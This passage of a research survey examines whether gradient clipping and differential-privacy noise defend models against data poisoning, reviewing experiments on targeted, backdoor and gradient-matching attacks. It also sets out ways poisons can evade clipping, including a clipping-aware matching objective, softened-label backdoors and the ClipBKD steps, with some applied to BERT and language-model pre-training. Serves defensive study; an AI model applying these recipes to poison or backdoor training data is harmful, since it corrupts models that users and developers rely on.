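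*Automatic Clipping* (2022) proves this equivalence for private training that rescales every gradient to a fixed length R. For SGD, with or without momentum, a run with length R, learning rate η and weight decay λ is equivalent to one with length 1, learning rate ηR and weight decay λ/R. Lowering R without adjusting anything else therefore lowers the effective learning rate.

A lower threshold can delay learning considerably. For gradient descent on convex losses, *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (2023) bounds the error remaining after T steps by two terms. The clipping term is proportional to 1/(T²C²), so halving the threshold C quadruples it. The analysis assumes that the full gradient is clipped, and this gradient shrinks towards zero as training succeeds, eventually falling below the threshold. The gradients of individual examples need not shrink, because at a minimum they only have to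 sum to zero, so with per-example clipping the slowdown may last until the end of training.

This makes it hard to interpret experiments in which attacks fail at low C. Clipping may have blocked the poison, or the model may not have moved far enough yet for the poison to take effect. In the earlier frog and airplane example, one clipped step left the target correctly classified and a second flipped it. A test that stopped after one step would have counted the attack as a failure. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher can train an unclipped model at a lower learning rate, or train the clipped model for longer, until both fit the clean data equally well. If attacks still fail more often on the clipped model, its smaller steps don't explain the difference.

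Scaling down all the gradients shrinks the steps of SGD but not those of Adam, a widely used alternative. Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and moves each parameter by η · m/√v. If all the gradients become ten times smaller, so do m and √v, and their ratio stays the same. *Differentially Private Generation of Small Images* (2020) uses this to show that once C is below every gradient's length, training with Adam becomes almost independent of C. A slight dependence remains because Adam adds a small constant to √v to avoid dividing by zero. *Automatic Clipping* proves a similar result for a whole family of adaptive optimisers.

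With Adam, then, lowering C below that point neither slows training nor gives extra protection. The limit ηkC/n does not apply, since Adam scales small gradients back up. Hong and colleagues used SGD in some tests and Adam in others, so the same clipping norm has different effects across their results.

### What noise adds

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, prove a guarantee that requires neither convexity nor a margin. Their attacker knows the whole training set and the training algorithm, including the noise distribution, but not the random values the algorithm will draw. The attacker may change any k training items, including their labels.

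An attacker's aim can be expressed as a score that depends on the trained model, which the attacker tries to lower on average over the training noise. If the training algorithm is differentially private with parameter ε (and δ = 0), and the score is never negative, then changing k examples cannot bring the average score below e^(−kε) times its value on clean data. Changing one example can lower the average by at most a factor of e^ε, so changing k examples one after another can lower it by at most a factor of e^(kε). Extending a guarantee about one example to k examples in this way is known as group privacy.

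For targeted poisoning, let the cost be 1 if the model classifies the target correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The average cost is then the probability of a correct prediction, and the attack can't reduce it below e^(−kε) times its original value. A second version of the theorem, for costs that are never positive, shows that the attack can't raise the probability of misclassifying the target above e^(kε) times its original value.

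Suppose a model trained on clean data misclassifies the target in 1% of runs. The table shows the highest misclassification rate possible under the theorem after k changes, for a strict ε of 0.1 and for the ε of 1.26 that Abadi and colleagues computed in the example given earlier.

| Changed examples (k) | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1.26 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 44% |
| 5 | 1.6% | no limit |
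| 20 | 7.4% | no limit |
| 50 | no limit | no limit |

At ε = 0.1, five poisons have little effect, whatever they look like. With fifty, the upper bound on the misclassification rate grows by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, to 148%, so it no longer limits the rate at all. The first version of the theorem still guarantees that the model classifies the target correctly in at least 0.7% of runs, but that is too low to be useful. To guarantee a misclassification rate under 50% against 500 poisons, the defender would need an ε below 0.008.

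DP-SGD also has a δ, which weakens the result slightly. With ε = 0.1, a δ of 0.00001 adds only 0.006 percentage points to the possible effect of five poisons. But the guaranteed rate of correct predictions then reaches zero at 93 poisons, whereas with δ = 0 it always stays above zero. The definition of ε matters more. Abadi and colleagues define it for adding or removing one example, so replacing a clean image with a poison counts as two changes, which doubles the exponent.

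The guarantee covers every possible attack, and actual attacks may do much less damage than it permits. Ma and colleagues attacked logistic and ridge regression made private by two other methods, which add noise to the training objective or to the finished model. On a synthetic set of 317 points with ε = 0.1, an attacker trying to raise the model's loss got it to 1.79 by changing all the points, but only to 0.60 by changing ten. Attacks were more effective with larger values of k and ε, as one would expect from the theorem. In all the experiments, the attacks did less damage than the theoretical limit allows. Ma and colleagues offer two possible reasons: the theorem uses nothing about the learner except its privacy, and their attacks may not have been the strongest available.

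Removing the noise removes the guarantee. In the privacy theorem that Song and colleagues use, ε is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the noise. Halving the noise doubles ε, and with no noise the theorem gives no finite ε to use in e^(kε). A better proof would not help, because training without noise is deterministic when the starting point and batch order are fixed. If the poison changes the final model, the exact model it produces has probability 1 on the poisoned data and 0 on the clean data, and no finite ε can bound the ratio of those probabilities. A random batch order doesn't solve the problem, because it allows only finitely many final models, and the poisoned runs will usually produce different ones from the clean runs.

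Clipping alone can still protect a target in two-class logistic regression if the target's margin is wide enough to satisfy the margin condition. For this model, the possible damage grows in proportion to k, not exponentially.

### Poisons that stay inside the threshold

All the limits so far allow the attacker to use the full length C. An attacker who knows the threshold can keep the poison's gradients just below it, so clipping never alters them. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan work out what such poisons do in a model simple enough to solve exactly in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026).

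The theory starts from the observation that, in language-model pre-training, the loss of quality on clean text seemed to follow a power law in the share of poisoned data. The solvable model is a linear regression with P parameters and D training examples, in which each example involves only one parameter. The strength of a clean example exceeds t with probability t^(−q), which is a heavy tail, so a few rare examples carry much of the information. Before the regression is fitted, any example whose contribution exceeds a threshold τ is scaled down with the same kind of formula as in gradient clipping. The formula is applied separately to the two quantities that make up the gradient of a squared error, not to the gradient itself.

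A poison in this model has an ordinary input and a label shifted by a fixed fraction of τ. Halder and colleagues show that when τ is large enough, both of the poison's quantities are below their thresholds, so the procedure leaves the poison unchanged.

Write ρ for the share of poisoned examples, and a, b, a′ and b′ for constants. When the number of parameters stays in proportion to the number of examples, the added error on clean data is

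a · τ^(−q) + b · ρ · τ²

When examples far outnumber parameters, it is

(a′ · τ^(−(q−1)) + b′ · ρ · τ)²

up to a constant factor. In both cases the poison's own contribution grows with the square of τ, so halving the threshold cuts it to a quarter. But a lower threshold also discards more of the rare, informative clean examples, and the terms with negative powers of τ measure that loss. The defender's best choice of τ balances the two, and it depends on ρ, which a defender will rarely know.

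Even with the best τ, the damage for q = 2 is proportional to the square root of ρ in the first case, so removing 99% of the poisons reduces it only tenfold. In the second case the damage is proportional to ρ, so the same removal reduces it a hundredfold. Simulations by Halder and colleagues matched both predictions, with the exponent of ρ moving from 1 to 0.5 as they raised the ratio of parameters to examples.

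The difference comes from how many clean examples reach the same parameter as each poison. When examples are plentiful, every parameter receives poisons, but it also receives many clean examples that dilute their effect. When examples are scarce, most parameters receive no poison, but a parameter that does receive one has only a few clean examples to counter it and shifts by an amount proportional to τ.

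Halder and colleagues measure average error over all clean data, and their poisons fall on parameters at random, so they did not study targeted attacks. They also describe the link between the regression and real language models as a hypothesis. Still, the scarce-data case resembles targeted poisoning in that the damage is confined to a few parts of the model. An attacker who could choose which parameter to hit might need only a few poisons to change the predictions that depend on it, and none of the poisons' gradients would have to exceed the clipping threshold.

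## Direct tests of clipping against one poison and against many

In theory, clipping alone can stop a single poison in some models, while in others it mainly raises the number of poisons an attacker needs. Hong and colleagues tested both effects in 2020 by setting the noise multiplier to zero and varying only the clipping norm. Before that, they checked whether poisons have unusually large gradients.

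### The length and direction of poison gradients

For the first measurements they used FashionMNIST, which has 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. They made 100 poisons by laying a faint or strong image of a coat over a picture of a dress and keeping the label "dress". They then compared the average gradients of the poisons and the clean examples over an epoch. The poisons' average gradient was longer, and the cosine between the two was negative, so they pointed in partly opposite directions. The difference in length was larger when they re-trained a finished model, because it had already learned the clean examples and the gradients of those examples had become small.

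By contrast, when Hong and colleagues made backdoor poisons by putting a white square on 1% of the images and labelling them all as coats, the poisons' gradients stood out only in the early epochs of re-training. By the end, the length ratio and the cosine had both moved towards zero, because the model had learned to associate the square with the coat label. Clipping can restrain poisons like these only while the model is still learning them.

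For targeted poisoning, they tracked the gradients in attacks on one target in Purchase-100, a set of customer purchase records. With ordinary SGD the attack succeeded, and the poison's gradient was on average 7.46 times as long as the clean gradient over 50 epochs. With DP-SGD the attack failed and the ratio averaged 1.14. The angle between the gradients also varied less, with the standard deviation of its cosine falling from 0.073 to 0.01.

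Clipping may not be the only cause of the fall from 7.46 to 1.14, because this run used a noise multiplier of 0.1 as well as a clipping norm of 4.0. If the recorded gradients include the noise, the noise could explain much of the change. Adding noise of similar length to two gradients brings the ratio of their lengths closer to 1. It also makes the cosine between them nearly constant, because random directions in a space with d dimensions are almost perpendicular, and their cosine has a standard deviation of about 1/√d. A logistic regression with 100 inputs and 100 classes has 10,100 parameters, so the standard deviation would be about 0.01, the same as the reported figure.

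The ratio of 7.46 may also exaggerate how unusual the poison was. If Hong and colleagues averaged the clean gradients over an epoch here too, those gradients partly cancelled, whereas the lone poison had no other poisons to cancel against. The average would then be shorter than a typical clean gradient. Individual clean gradients could be much closer in length to the poison's gradient than their average was, and a cap low enough to shorten the poison's gradient would also shorten many clean ones.

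In an indiscriminate attack that flipped labels at random, clipping without noise at a norm of 4.0 lowered the ratio only from 2.53 to 2.22. Clipping did not help against a stronger indiscriminate attack, which fills the training set with thousands of copies of three images. At a clipping norm of 2.0, the relative accuracy drop was larger than with no defence (0.217 against 0.178).

### How the attacks worked

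The targeted attack was feature collision, with which Shafahi and colleagues had needed only one poison in transfer learning. Hong and colleagues ran it against three models: a logistic regression on 10,000 Purchase-100 records, a multi-layer perceptron (a network of fully connected layers) on FashionMNIST, and a small network with two convolutional layers on CIFAR-10. The attacker knew each model and its parameters. The one-shot experiment went as follows:

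1. Train the model on clean data for 100 epochs.
2. Choose 100 test inputs from one class as the intended targets.
3. For each target, choose 100 inputs from another class whose features are close to the target's, and try to make a poison from each. Keep the poison only if its features end up within a distance of 3.5 of the target's.
4. Add one poison to the training data, re-train for 50 epochs, and check the target's label along the way.

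An attack on a target counted as a success if any candidate poison led to a misclassification at any epoch, as long as overall accuracy held up. With 100 candidates and 50 epochs, a target could have up to 5,000 chances to be misclassified. The success rates measure how many targets have at least one poison that works, and a typical poison would do much worse. This measure suits a worst-case attacker, who can rehearse the re-training and pick the best candidate.

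The attack is a little odd for the purchase records. Logistic regression has no hidden layers, so its features are presumably just its inputs, and a poison that collides with the target is a record that closely resembles the target's but has a different label. A human checker probably could not tell whether a list of 100 purchases has the right label.

### One poison

Hong and colleagues clipped at norms of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.1. They quote these results for clipping with no noise:

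| Model and data | C | Success without defence | Success with clipping | Relative accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Purchase-100 | 0.1 | 46.58% | 9.33% | under 0.1 |
| Multi-layer perceptron, FashionMNIST | 1.0 | plotted only | 1.33% | 0.04 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 50.00% | 21.00% | 0.48 |

On the purchase records and the clothing pictures, a single poison could flip few targets after clipping, and the models stayed useful. On CIFAR-10, clipping more than halved the success rate, but a fifth of the targets were still exposed and the model lost almost half its accuracy. A classifier that had been right 70% of the time would be right about 36% of the time, and few people would accept that loss for partial protection.

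Hong and colleagues then added noise. On Purchase-100, a clipping norm of 4.0 with a noise multiplier of 0.01 gave a success rate of 8.97% (7 of 78 targets), compared with 9.33% (7 of 75) for clipping alone. On FashionMNIST, a clipping norm of 2.0 with a multiplier of 0.8 gave no successes, compared with 1 in 75 for clipping alone. They conclude that noise reduces the attacker's success further, but the differences are based on very few targets.

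Noise made a clearer difference on CIFAR-10, where it improved accuracy at a given level of protection. A noise multiplier of 0.4 gave an attack success rate of 21.21%, about the same as clipping alone, but the relative accuracy drop was 0.15 instead of 0.48. Adding noise does not normally restore accuracy, so this run presumably used a higher clipping norm than the 0.1 used without noise. If so, the two runs differed in clipping norm as well as noise.

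None of this depended on a useful privacy guarantee. At a noise multiplier of 0.01, the noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of 1% of the largest contribution a single example can make, which hides almost nothing. This fits the argument in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?* (Jagielski and Oprea, 2021) that differential privacy is not itself a defence and that robust training algorithms explain much of its apparent success.

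### Several poisons

The tests with several poisons used only Purchase-100, with the logistic regression and a multi-layer perceptron. Clipping the logistic regression's gradients hardly affected the attack's success rate, which stayed at 94.67% or more at every clipping norm, but the average number of poisons in a successful attack rose from 1.08 at C = 8.0 to 5.43 at C = 0.1. Clipping reduced accuracy by only 0.011.

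This result fits the theoretical argument that clipping raises the number of poisons an attack needs. Hong and colleagues also tried clipping norms (C) below 0.1. The number of poisons needed stopped rising and accuracy got worse, as one would expect once C is below nearly every gradient's length.

Five or six poisons among 10,000 records make up about 0.05% of the training data, while the common budget of 1% would allow 100. An attacker who can insert one record can often insert six, so needing the extra poisons would matter mainly where each record is hard to insert, for example because it requires a real purchase or a verified account.

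The increase may also be smaller than fivefold, because the starting figure of 1.08 is hard to reconcile with the one-shot results. An attack needs at least one poison, so if the average was 1.08, at least 92% of the successful attacks used exactly one. One poison must then have flipped at least 87% of the targets at C = 8.0, whereas the one-shot attack on an undefended model flipped 46.58%. In a separate experiment, Hong and colleagues report an average of 1.79 poisons for the undefended model. That average is consistent with the one-shot result if 34 of 73 targets needed one poison and the other 39 needed about two and a half each. Compared with 1.79, clipping at 0.1 roughly tripled the number of poisons needed.

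Heavy noise did reduce the success rate. With a clipping norm of 4.0 and a noise multiplier of 0.4, the attack on the logistic regression succeeded 7.14% of the time and needed 27.5 poisons on average. With a multiplier of 1.0, the attack on the perceptron never succeeded. But both models were too inaccurate to deploy. The relative accuracy drops were 0.748 for the logistic regression and 0.612 for the perceptron, so they kept about 25% and 39% of their accuracy.

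According to Hong and colleagues, the noise stops the gradients of several poisons from pointing in the same direction. But standard DP-SGD adds a single random vector to the sum of the clipped gradients, which leaves the angles between the poisons' gradients unchanged. The noise can mask the poisons' combined gradient, but it can also mask that of the clean examples. Hong and colleagues note that clean gradients shrink during training while the noise stays the same size, and suggest scaling the noise to the average gradient length of the previous epoch. That would give up the privacy guarantee, and they did not test it.

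### Defending only one stage of training

Hong and colleagues tested DP-Adam, the Adam optimiser with clipping and noise, as a defence for the logistic regression on Purchase-100. They used a clipping norm of 4.0 and a noise multiplier of 0.01, and tested two cases. In the first, the defender controls only the re-training, like a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model. In the second, the defender controls only the original training, like a company that publishes a model for others to fine-tune.

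| Original training | Re-training with poison | Success with one poison | Success with several | Average poisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Undefended | 34 of 73 (46.58%) | 73 of 73 (100%) | 1.79 |
| Undefended | Defended | 13 of 73 (17.81%) | 45 of 73 (61.64%) | 2.47 |
| Defended | Undefended | 13 of 78 (16.67%) | 78 of 78 (100%) | 3.47 |

Either half of the defence alone cut the success of a single poison by nearly two thirds. Using the same settings in both stages left 7 of 78 targets exposed, so the effects of the two halves seem to add up.

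The second row is some of the better evidence that clipping does more than slow training down. Because Adam scales small gradients back up, clipping could matter here only if it shortened the poison's gradient by more than the clean examples' gradients. The noise could also explain the result. It was small compared with a clipped gradient, but Adam can magnify it for parameters whose gradients are otherwise close to zero. The attack with several poisons also succeeded less often here than under clipping without noise, where its success rate never fell below 94.67%. A run of clipped Adam without noise would show how much the noise contributed.

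In the third row, nothing limited the poison's gradient while the poison was in the data, so the protection must have come from the model that the defended training produced. To find out why, Hong and colleagues trained two small networks on a toy problem, 1,000 points in a plane forming two interlocking crescents. The network trained with DP-SGD had a more complicated boundary, with a narrower band of uncertainty around it. They infer that such a model is more confident about each target, so a poison has to move the parameters further to flip one. This agrees with the margin condition for linear classifiers. But the toy networks used a noise multiplier of 1.0, a hundred times the value in the table, and a logistic regression can't have a complicated boundary. Measuring the targets' margins in the purchase models would have tested the explanation directly.

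### Weaknesses in the evidence

The tests used few targets. If we treat the targets as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate is 36% to 58% for the undefended logistic regression and 5% to 18% for the clipped one. Chance alone probably doesn't explain that difference, but it could explain many of the smaller ones. One success in 75 is compatible with a true rate as high as 7%. All the targets for each model also came from a single class, so the intervals don't account for other classes being easier or harder to attack.

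The percentages do not match the stated 100 targets for each model. The Purchase-100 and FashionMNIST percentages imply 73, 75 or 78 targets, depending on the setting. Some of the 100 were probably left out because no poison came close enough or because the model already misclassified them. In either case, the defended and undefended models faced slightly different sets of targets. With so few successes, losing a handful of easy targets from one set could noticeably change its success rate.

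The accuracy condition is a more serious problem. An attack is supposed to count as a success only if the relative accuracy drop stays below 0.05. If the drop is measured against the clean, undefended model, no attack on the CIFAR-10 network at C = 0.1 could qualify, because the defence alone causes a drop of 0.48. But the reported success rate there is 21%, so Hong and colleagues must have used another baseline, perhaps the defended model before re-training.

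That reading makes a success rate of zero hard to explain. A model that has lost more than half its accuracy will misclassify many test inputs without any poison, and the attack counts as successful if the model misclassifies the target at any of 50 epochs. A rate of zero makes sense only if the count excluded targets that were already unstable, or if the accuracy condition ruled out every attack.

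The same counting rule could make clipping look better than it is. A target close to the boundary may change label from one epoch to the next because the parameters are still moving slightly, and clipping makes such changes less frequent by keeping the steps smaller. Some of the attacks counted as successes without clipping could therefore be targets that would have changed label anyway. Retraining each model on unpoisoned data would show how many.

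The experiments also used only one learning rate for each model. At the logistic regression's rate of 0.08, a clipped SGD step can move the parameters by at most 0.64 when C = 8 and 0.008 when C = 0.1. Severe undertraining is unlikely in that model, because its accuracy barely fell at C = 0.1 and several poisons together still flipped nearly every target. But a single poison might have succeeded after 200 epochs or at a higher learning rate. Severe undertraining is much more plausible in the CIFAR-10 network, which lost nearly half its accuracy. The attack's success rate may have fallen there partly because the network had not learned much from any of its data.

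Later work on backdoors suggests that the missing comparison would matter. In *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023) re-trained the final layers of a large image network on CIFAR-10, with triggers on half the images of one class. They held the noise multiplier at 5.6 and varied the clipping norm. With SGD, the attack's success varied with the clipping norm in one way at a learning rate of 0.1 and in another at 0.01. The RMSProp optimiser gave different results again. They suspect that a model trained with tiny steps and heavy noise may fail to learn ordinary images but still pick up the repetitive trigger. Because of the heavy noise, these results don't isolate the effect of clipping either, but they make it risky to generalise from a single learning rate.

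Finally, the attacker knew the model but used feature collision, which does not account for how clipping will change the poison's gradient. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) reports that many poisoning attacks do much worse under clipping, even without noise, and then presents a backdoor attack redesigned to withstand it. The networks were also far smaller than ResNet-18, the usual victim model in later attacks.

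### The search for a replication

A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no replication that tests targeted poisoning while varying only per-example clipping. The original study is a preprint. Hong links to its code on GitHub, so it should be feasible to repeat the experiments with more targets and the missing controls.

In the nearest thing to a replication, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021, *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*) tested clipping alone, noise alone and both together against backdoors in three kinds of text model. In their simpler attack, the trigger was the phrase "differential privacy" at the start of a text, and the poisoned examples had a changed label. They measured how often the attacker's chosen error occurred with the trigger and subtracted how often it occurred without it. This excludes mistakes that a weakened model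 would make anyway, which the experiments on targeted poisoning had not clearly done.

The table gives their results for a convolutional network under clipping alone. Each cell lists the attack's success rate, then the model's accuracy.

| Data and number of poisons | C = 1 | C = 10⁻⁴ | C = 10⁻⁵ | C = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia, encyclopedia entries, 500 | 95.0% / 98.4% | 98.8% / 98.6% | 0.2% / 98.5% | 0.1% / 97.8% |
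| IMDb, film reviews, 100 | 88.2% / 88.1% | 66.8% / 88.2% | 51.6% / 88.1% | 2.7% / 83.9% |
| TREC, short questions, 25 | 98.7% / 91.0% | 97.5% / 91.0% | 93.8% / 86.8% | 80.2% / 78.2% |

On DBPedia, clipping alone defeated 500 poisons without reducing accuracy, so an attacker can't always get around a cap by using many poisons. The 500 poisons were only 0.09% of the 560,000 training texts, which helps the defender. But on TREC, 25 poisons still worked under every cap that left the model usable. Xu, Wang and colleagues suggest that the trigger is harder to suppress there because the questions are very short, so the trigger makes up a large part of each one.

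The right clipping norm was also hard to guess. On DBPedia, the attack went from almost always succeeding to almost never succeeding as the norm was lowered from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵, with no telltale change in the model's accuracy. (The paper's main text places the drop at 10⁻⁴, which disagrees with its full table of results.) A defender who doesn't know about an attack can't measure its success rate, and so can't use that rate to choose the norm. When the attacker used a trigger optimised against the model, the same network on DBPedia was still vulnerable 76.8% of the time at 10⁻⁶, and only a norm of 10⁻⁷ stopped the attack.

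Slow training is a less convincing explanation for the DBPedia result, because the clipped network classified clean text as accurately as the unclipped one. It is still possible, since training ended when the model stopped improving for several epochs, which could have happened after it had learned the clean data but before it had learned the trigger.

Noise and clipping could also work together. With the language model BERT on DBPedia, a clipping norm of 10⁻³ alone left the attack's success at 99.4%, and a noise multiplier of 0.005 alone left it at 99.2%. Together they reduced it to 44.5%. On this dataset, however, combining them helped only because the clipping norm was too loose, since lowering it to 10⁻⁵ without noise stopped the attack completely at the same accuracy of 99.2%.

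In these backdoor attacks, all the poisons share a phrase and a wrong label. The clean-label attack on one chosen image has no such phrase for the model to learn, so clipping could work better or worse against it.

Two papers isolate the effect of clipping but study different threats. *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) studies training that estimates gradients without backpropagation. Clipping raised test accuracy from 68.1% to 73.7% when 30% of the labels were wrong at random, but random errors don't reinforce one another the way an attacker's poisons do. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) measures whether models repeat planted text. About 45% of the texts planted 50 times could be extracted from VaultGemma with or without clipping, whereas DP-SGD with an ε of 5 prevented every extraction in all four models tested.

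## Attacks on training from scratch and attackers who know the defence

Most of the direct tests of clipping used small models and attacks that were not adapted to the defence. Two studies ran a harder test, using gradient matching against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch with noisy, clipped gradients. In gradient matching, hundreds of poisoned examples together imitate the gradient of a mislabelled target. Both studies clipped the gradient of the whole batch, so they provide little evidence about per-example clipping.

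### Gradient matching against noisy training

Geiping and colleagues tested gradient clipping with added noise in their own CIFAR-10 set-up, where the attack succeeds about 90% of the time against an undefended network with an accuracy of about 92%. They fixed the clipping norm at 1 and raised the noise. When there was enough noise to bring the attack's success rate below 15%, accuracy had fallen by more than 20 percentage points, to around 70%.

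They varied only the noise because, following Hong and colleagues, they believed that noise is what makes DP-SGD useful against poisoning. That was reasonable for an attack with hundreds of poisons, since only heavy noise had much effect against several poisons in Hong's tests.

The experiment shows that this kind of noise stops gradient matching at a large loss of accuracy, but it doesn't show why the attack fails at high noise. The noise may act on the poisons specifically, or the attack may fail because a network that has reached only 70% accuracy has learned less from all its data, including the poisons. Yang and colleagues found that gradient matching succeeded less often after 40 epochs than after 200, which is consistent with the second explanation. Stopping an ordinary network at 70% accuracy and counting the successful attacks would separate the two.

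### The comparison in *DP-InstaHide*

*DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) uses the same network, poison budget and pixel limit to compare DP-SGD with a defence that alters the training images instead of the gradients. This defence mainly uses mixup, which averages several images and their labels in the same proportions. In four-way mixup, each poison makes up only a quarter of the mixed image, and the rest usually comes from clean images.

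Against DP-SGD with a noise level of 0.01, gradient matching succeeded 86.25% of the time. Against four-way mixup it succeeded 5% of the time. The difference is far too large to be chance, but it compares mixup with one weak setting of DP-SGD. The success rate under DP-SGD is close to the 90% that Geiping and colleagues found with no defence at all. (The paper gives 20 trials for every defence in this comparison, but 86.25% can't come from 20 single runs. It would fit 69 successes in 80, the number of runs in the *Witches' Brew* design.)

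The noise was also too weak to give any useful privacy. With batch-level clipping at C = 1, swapping one example can change the clipped gradient by up to 2. If the noise in each gradient entry has standard deviation 0.01, a change of 2 is 200 times larger than the noise along its direction.

Borgnia and colleagues clipped at batch level because their ResNet-18 contains batch normalisation, which rules out standard per-example clipping. They write that DP-SGD defences fail against advanced attacks, citing *Witches' Brew*. Neither paper shows this for DP-SGD as Abadi and colleagues defined it, because neither limited the contribution of any single poison.

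The mixup result weakened once the attacker prepared for it. Borgnia and colleagues repeated the attack with an attacker who knew which alteration the victim would use:

| Alteration of the training images | Attacker unaware | Attacker prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way mixup | 45% | 73% |
| Four-way mixup | 5% | 55% |
| Cutout (blacks out a patch) | 60% | 81% |
| CutMix (pastes in a patch of another image) | 75% | 60% |
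| MaxUp with cutout (trains on the worst of four versions) | 5% | 20% |

Each figure comes from about 20 attacks, so the apparent fall for CutMix could easily be chance. The rise for four-way mixup, from one success in 20 to more than half, is too large to explain that way easily. Four-way mixup had looked nearly perfect mostly because the earlier attack was not designed to overcome it.

Borgnia and colleagues also prove a privacy guarantee for mixup followed by random noise on the pixels. Mixing k images makes the guarantee at least k times stronger than noise alone. For four images, a noise scale of 16/255 and a data set the size of CIFAR-10, their formula gives an ε of about 210. Under Ma and colleagues' theorem, an ε that large does not rule out any attack, so only the experiments by Borgnia and colleagues support the protection they report.

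### Building the defence into the attack

An attacker who knows how the victim trains can run the same steps while making the poisons. Geiping and colleagues did this for the noise in their own test. They clipped the poisons' gradient and added freshly drawn noise each time before computing B, the mismatch between that gradient and the one they wanted. The attacker has to know the noise level to do this. They call the method naive but report that it is a good baseline counter-attack.

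If the simulated clipping applies to the poisons' combined gradient s, as batch-level clipping would, it makes no difference by itself. B depends on the angle between s and the attacker's gradient a, and clipping s doesn't change that angle. With noise z added afterwards, the attacker is trying to maximise

a · (Clip(s) + z) / (‖a‖ · ‖Clip(s) + z‖)

Over many draws of the noise z, a · z averages to zero. If the noise is much longer than the clipped gradient, the length in the denominator hardly depends on s. This leaves roughly a · Clip(s) divided by a constant, which grows with the alignment between s and a and with the length of s, up to C. Simulating the noise therefore steers the search towards poisons whose gradients are both large and well aligned with a.

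Per-example clipping requires a different change. Suppose an attacker wants to push the model in the direction (1, 0) and has made five poisons, one with gradient (3, 4) and four with gradient (0, −1). Their sum is (3, 0), which points in exactly the intended direction. With C = 1, clipping shortens the long gradient to (0.6, 0.8) and leaves the others unchanged. The sum becomes (0.6, −3.2), which is 79 degrees away from the intended direction.

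An attacker who ignores the clipping would believe that these poisons were ideal. The obvious remedy is to clip each poison's gradient before adding them up, and to minimise

B = 1 − a · (Clip(g₁) + … + Clip(g_k)) / (‖a‖ · ‖Clip(g₁) + … + Clip(g_k)‖)

This takes more computation than ordinary gradient matching because it needs a separate gradient for every poison, though not for the clean images. Neither Geiping and colleagues nor Borgnia and colleagues tried it. A proper test would run this attack on a ResNet-18 with group normalisation in place of batch normalisation, using no noise and several values of C, and compare the results with the same network trained without clipping. Without such a test, a failure of ordinary gradient matching under per-example clipping might only mean that the attacker had optimised the poisons for the sum of the unclipped gradients instead of the clipped ones.

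### Poisons with short gradients

Attackers can also get around clipping by making poisons whose gradients are short enough to pass through unchanged. Ali, Nepal and colleagues (2020) did this with a backdoor attack in *HaS-Nets*. An ordinary backdoor poison carries the trigger and a label that puts all the probability on the attacker's chosen class. They instead softened the label, for example by giving the chosen class a probability of 0.4 and dividing the other 0.6 equally among the remaining nine classes.

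With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient is roughly proportional to the difference between the network's predicted probabilities and the label. If the network is certain of an image's true class, this difference has length 1.41 for an ordinary wrong label and 1.03 for the softened label. The reduction is modest at first but grows as the network learns. Once the network's predictions match the softened label, with 0.4 for the chosen class and 0.067 for each of the other nine, the softened poison's gradient is zero, while an ordinary poison's difference still has length 0.63. The attack has worked by then, because the chosen class has the highest probability of the ten.

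Ali and colleagues tested this on a multi-layer perceptron trained on FashionMNIST, with 600 poisons, a clipping norm of 4.0 and noise of 0.01. The attacker did not know the clipping norm or the noise level. The ordinary backdoor succeeded 10–20% of the time, and the softened version reached 63%. They suggest, but do not claim to have shown, that the softened poisons did better because their gradients survived clipping. They did not measure the gradients or test clipping without noise, and the success rate varied widely from epoch to epoch.

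On a convolutional network, by contrast, the ordinary backdoor did better. Ali and colleagues attribute this to the noise, which affects short gradients more than long ones. Noise of 1.0 stopped the attack when 1% of the training data was poisoned, but with 3% poisoned an attack still succeeded 85.9% of the time.

If that explanation is right, clipping and noise together limit an attacker in a way that neither does alone, because clipping shortens long gradients and noise masks short ones. Under clipping without noise, an attacker can keep the gradients short and needs only more poisons or more epochs.

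The method is poorly suited to clean-label poisoning, where the attacker doesn't control the labels and a human checker would label a picture "frog", not "40% frog". The underlying idea is easier to apply, because a correctly labelled image that the network already classifies well also has a small gradient, and gradient matching starts from correctly labelled images.

### Poisons aimed where clean data hardly vary

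*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* presents a more direct attempt to beat clipping, although its purpose was to measure privacy. With δ = 0, k poisons can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^(kε), so an auditor can find a lower bound on ε by training 500 models on clean data and 500 on poisoned data, and applying a test that tries to tell them apart. If the test flags poisoned models with probability p₁ and clean ones with probability p₀, then

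ε ≥ ln(p₁/p₀) / k

The auditor uses cautious estimates of both probabilities, so the bound holds with 99% confidence. With 500 models of each kind, even perfect separation gives a bound of 4.54. A bound above zero means the poisons had a detectable effect on the model.

Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea first used an ordinary backdoor, a white square in the corner of some FashionMNIST images, on models trained to tell T-shirts from trousers. Training with clipping but no noise gives no finite ε, so the audit should have produced a high bound on ε, but the bound never exceeded 0.11.

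They explain the failure with logistic regression, where the gradient of a poison is its input x_p multiplied by the model's error on it. Ordinary poisons rely on making that error large. Without clipping, doubling the error halves the number of poisons needed for the same effect. With clipping, doubling the error has no further effect once the gradient is longer than the clipping threshold C.

Clipping leaves only the direction of the push under the attacker's control, and a short push is easiest to notice in the direction along which models trained on clean data differ least. Suppose the clipped poisons move the parameters by 0.2 in total. If clean models differ along the direction of the push with a standard deviation of 1, the push is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. If the standard deviation is only 0.02, the same push amounts to ten standard deviations.

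The clipping-aware attack, called ClipBKD, works as follows:

1. Take the matrix of training inputs and compute its singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions and measures how strongly the data extend along each one.
2. Choose the direction with the smallest singular value, and scale it to about the length of an ordinary input. This is the poison.
3. Give it the label that a trained model considers least likely.
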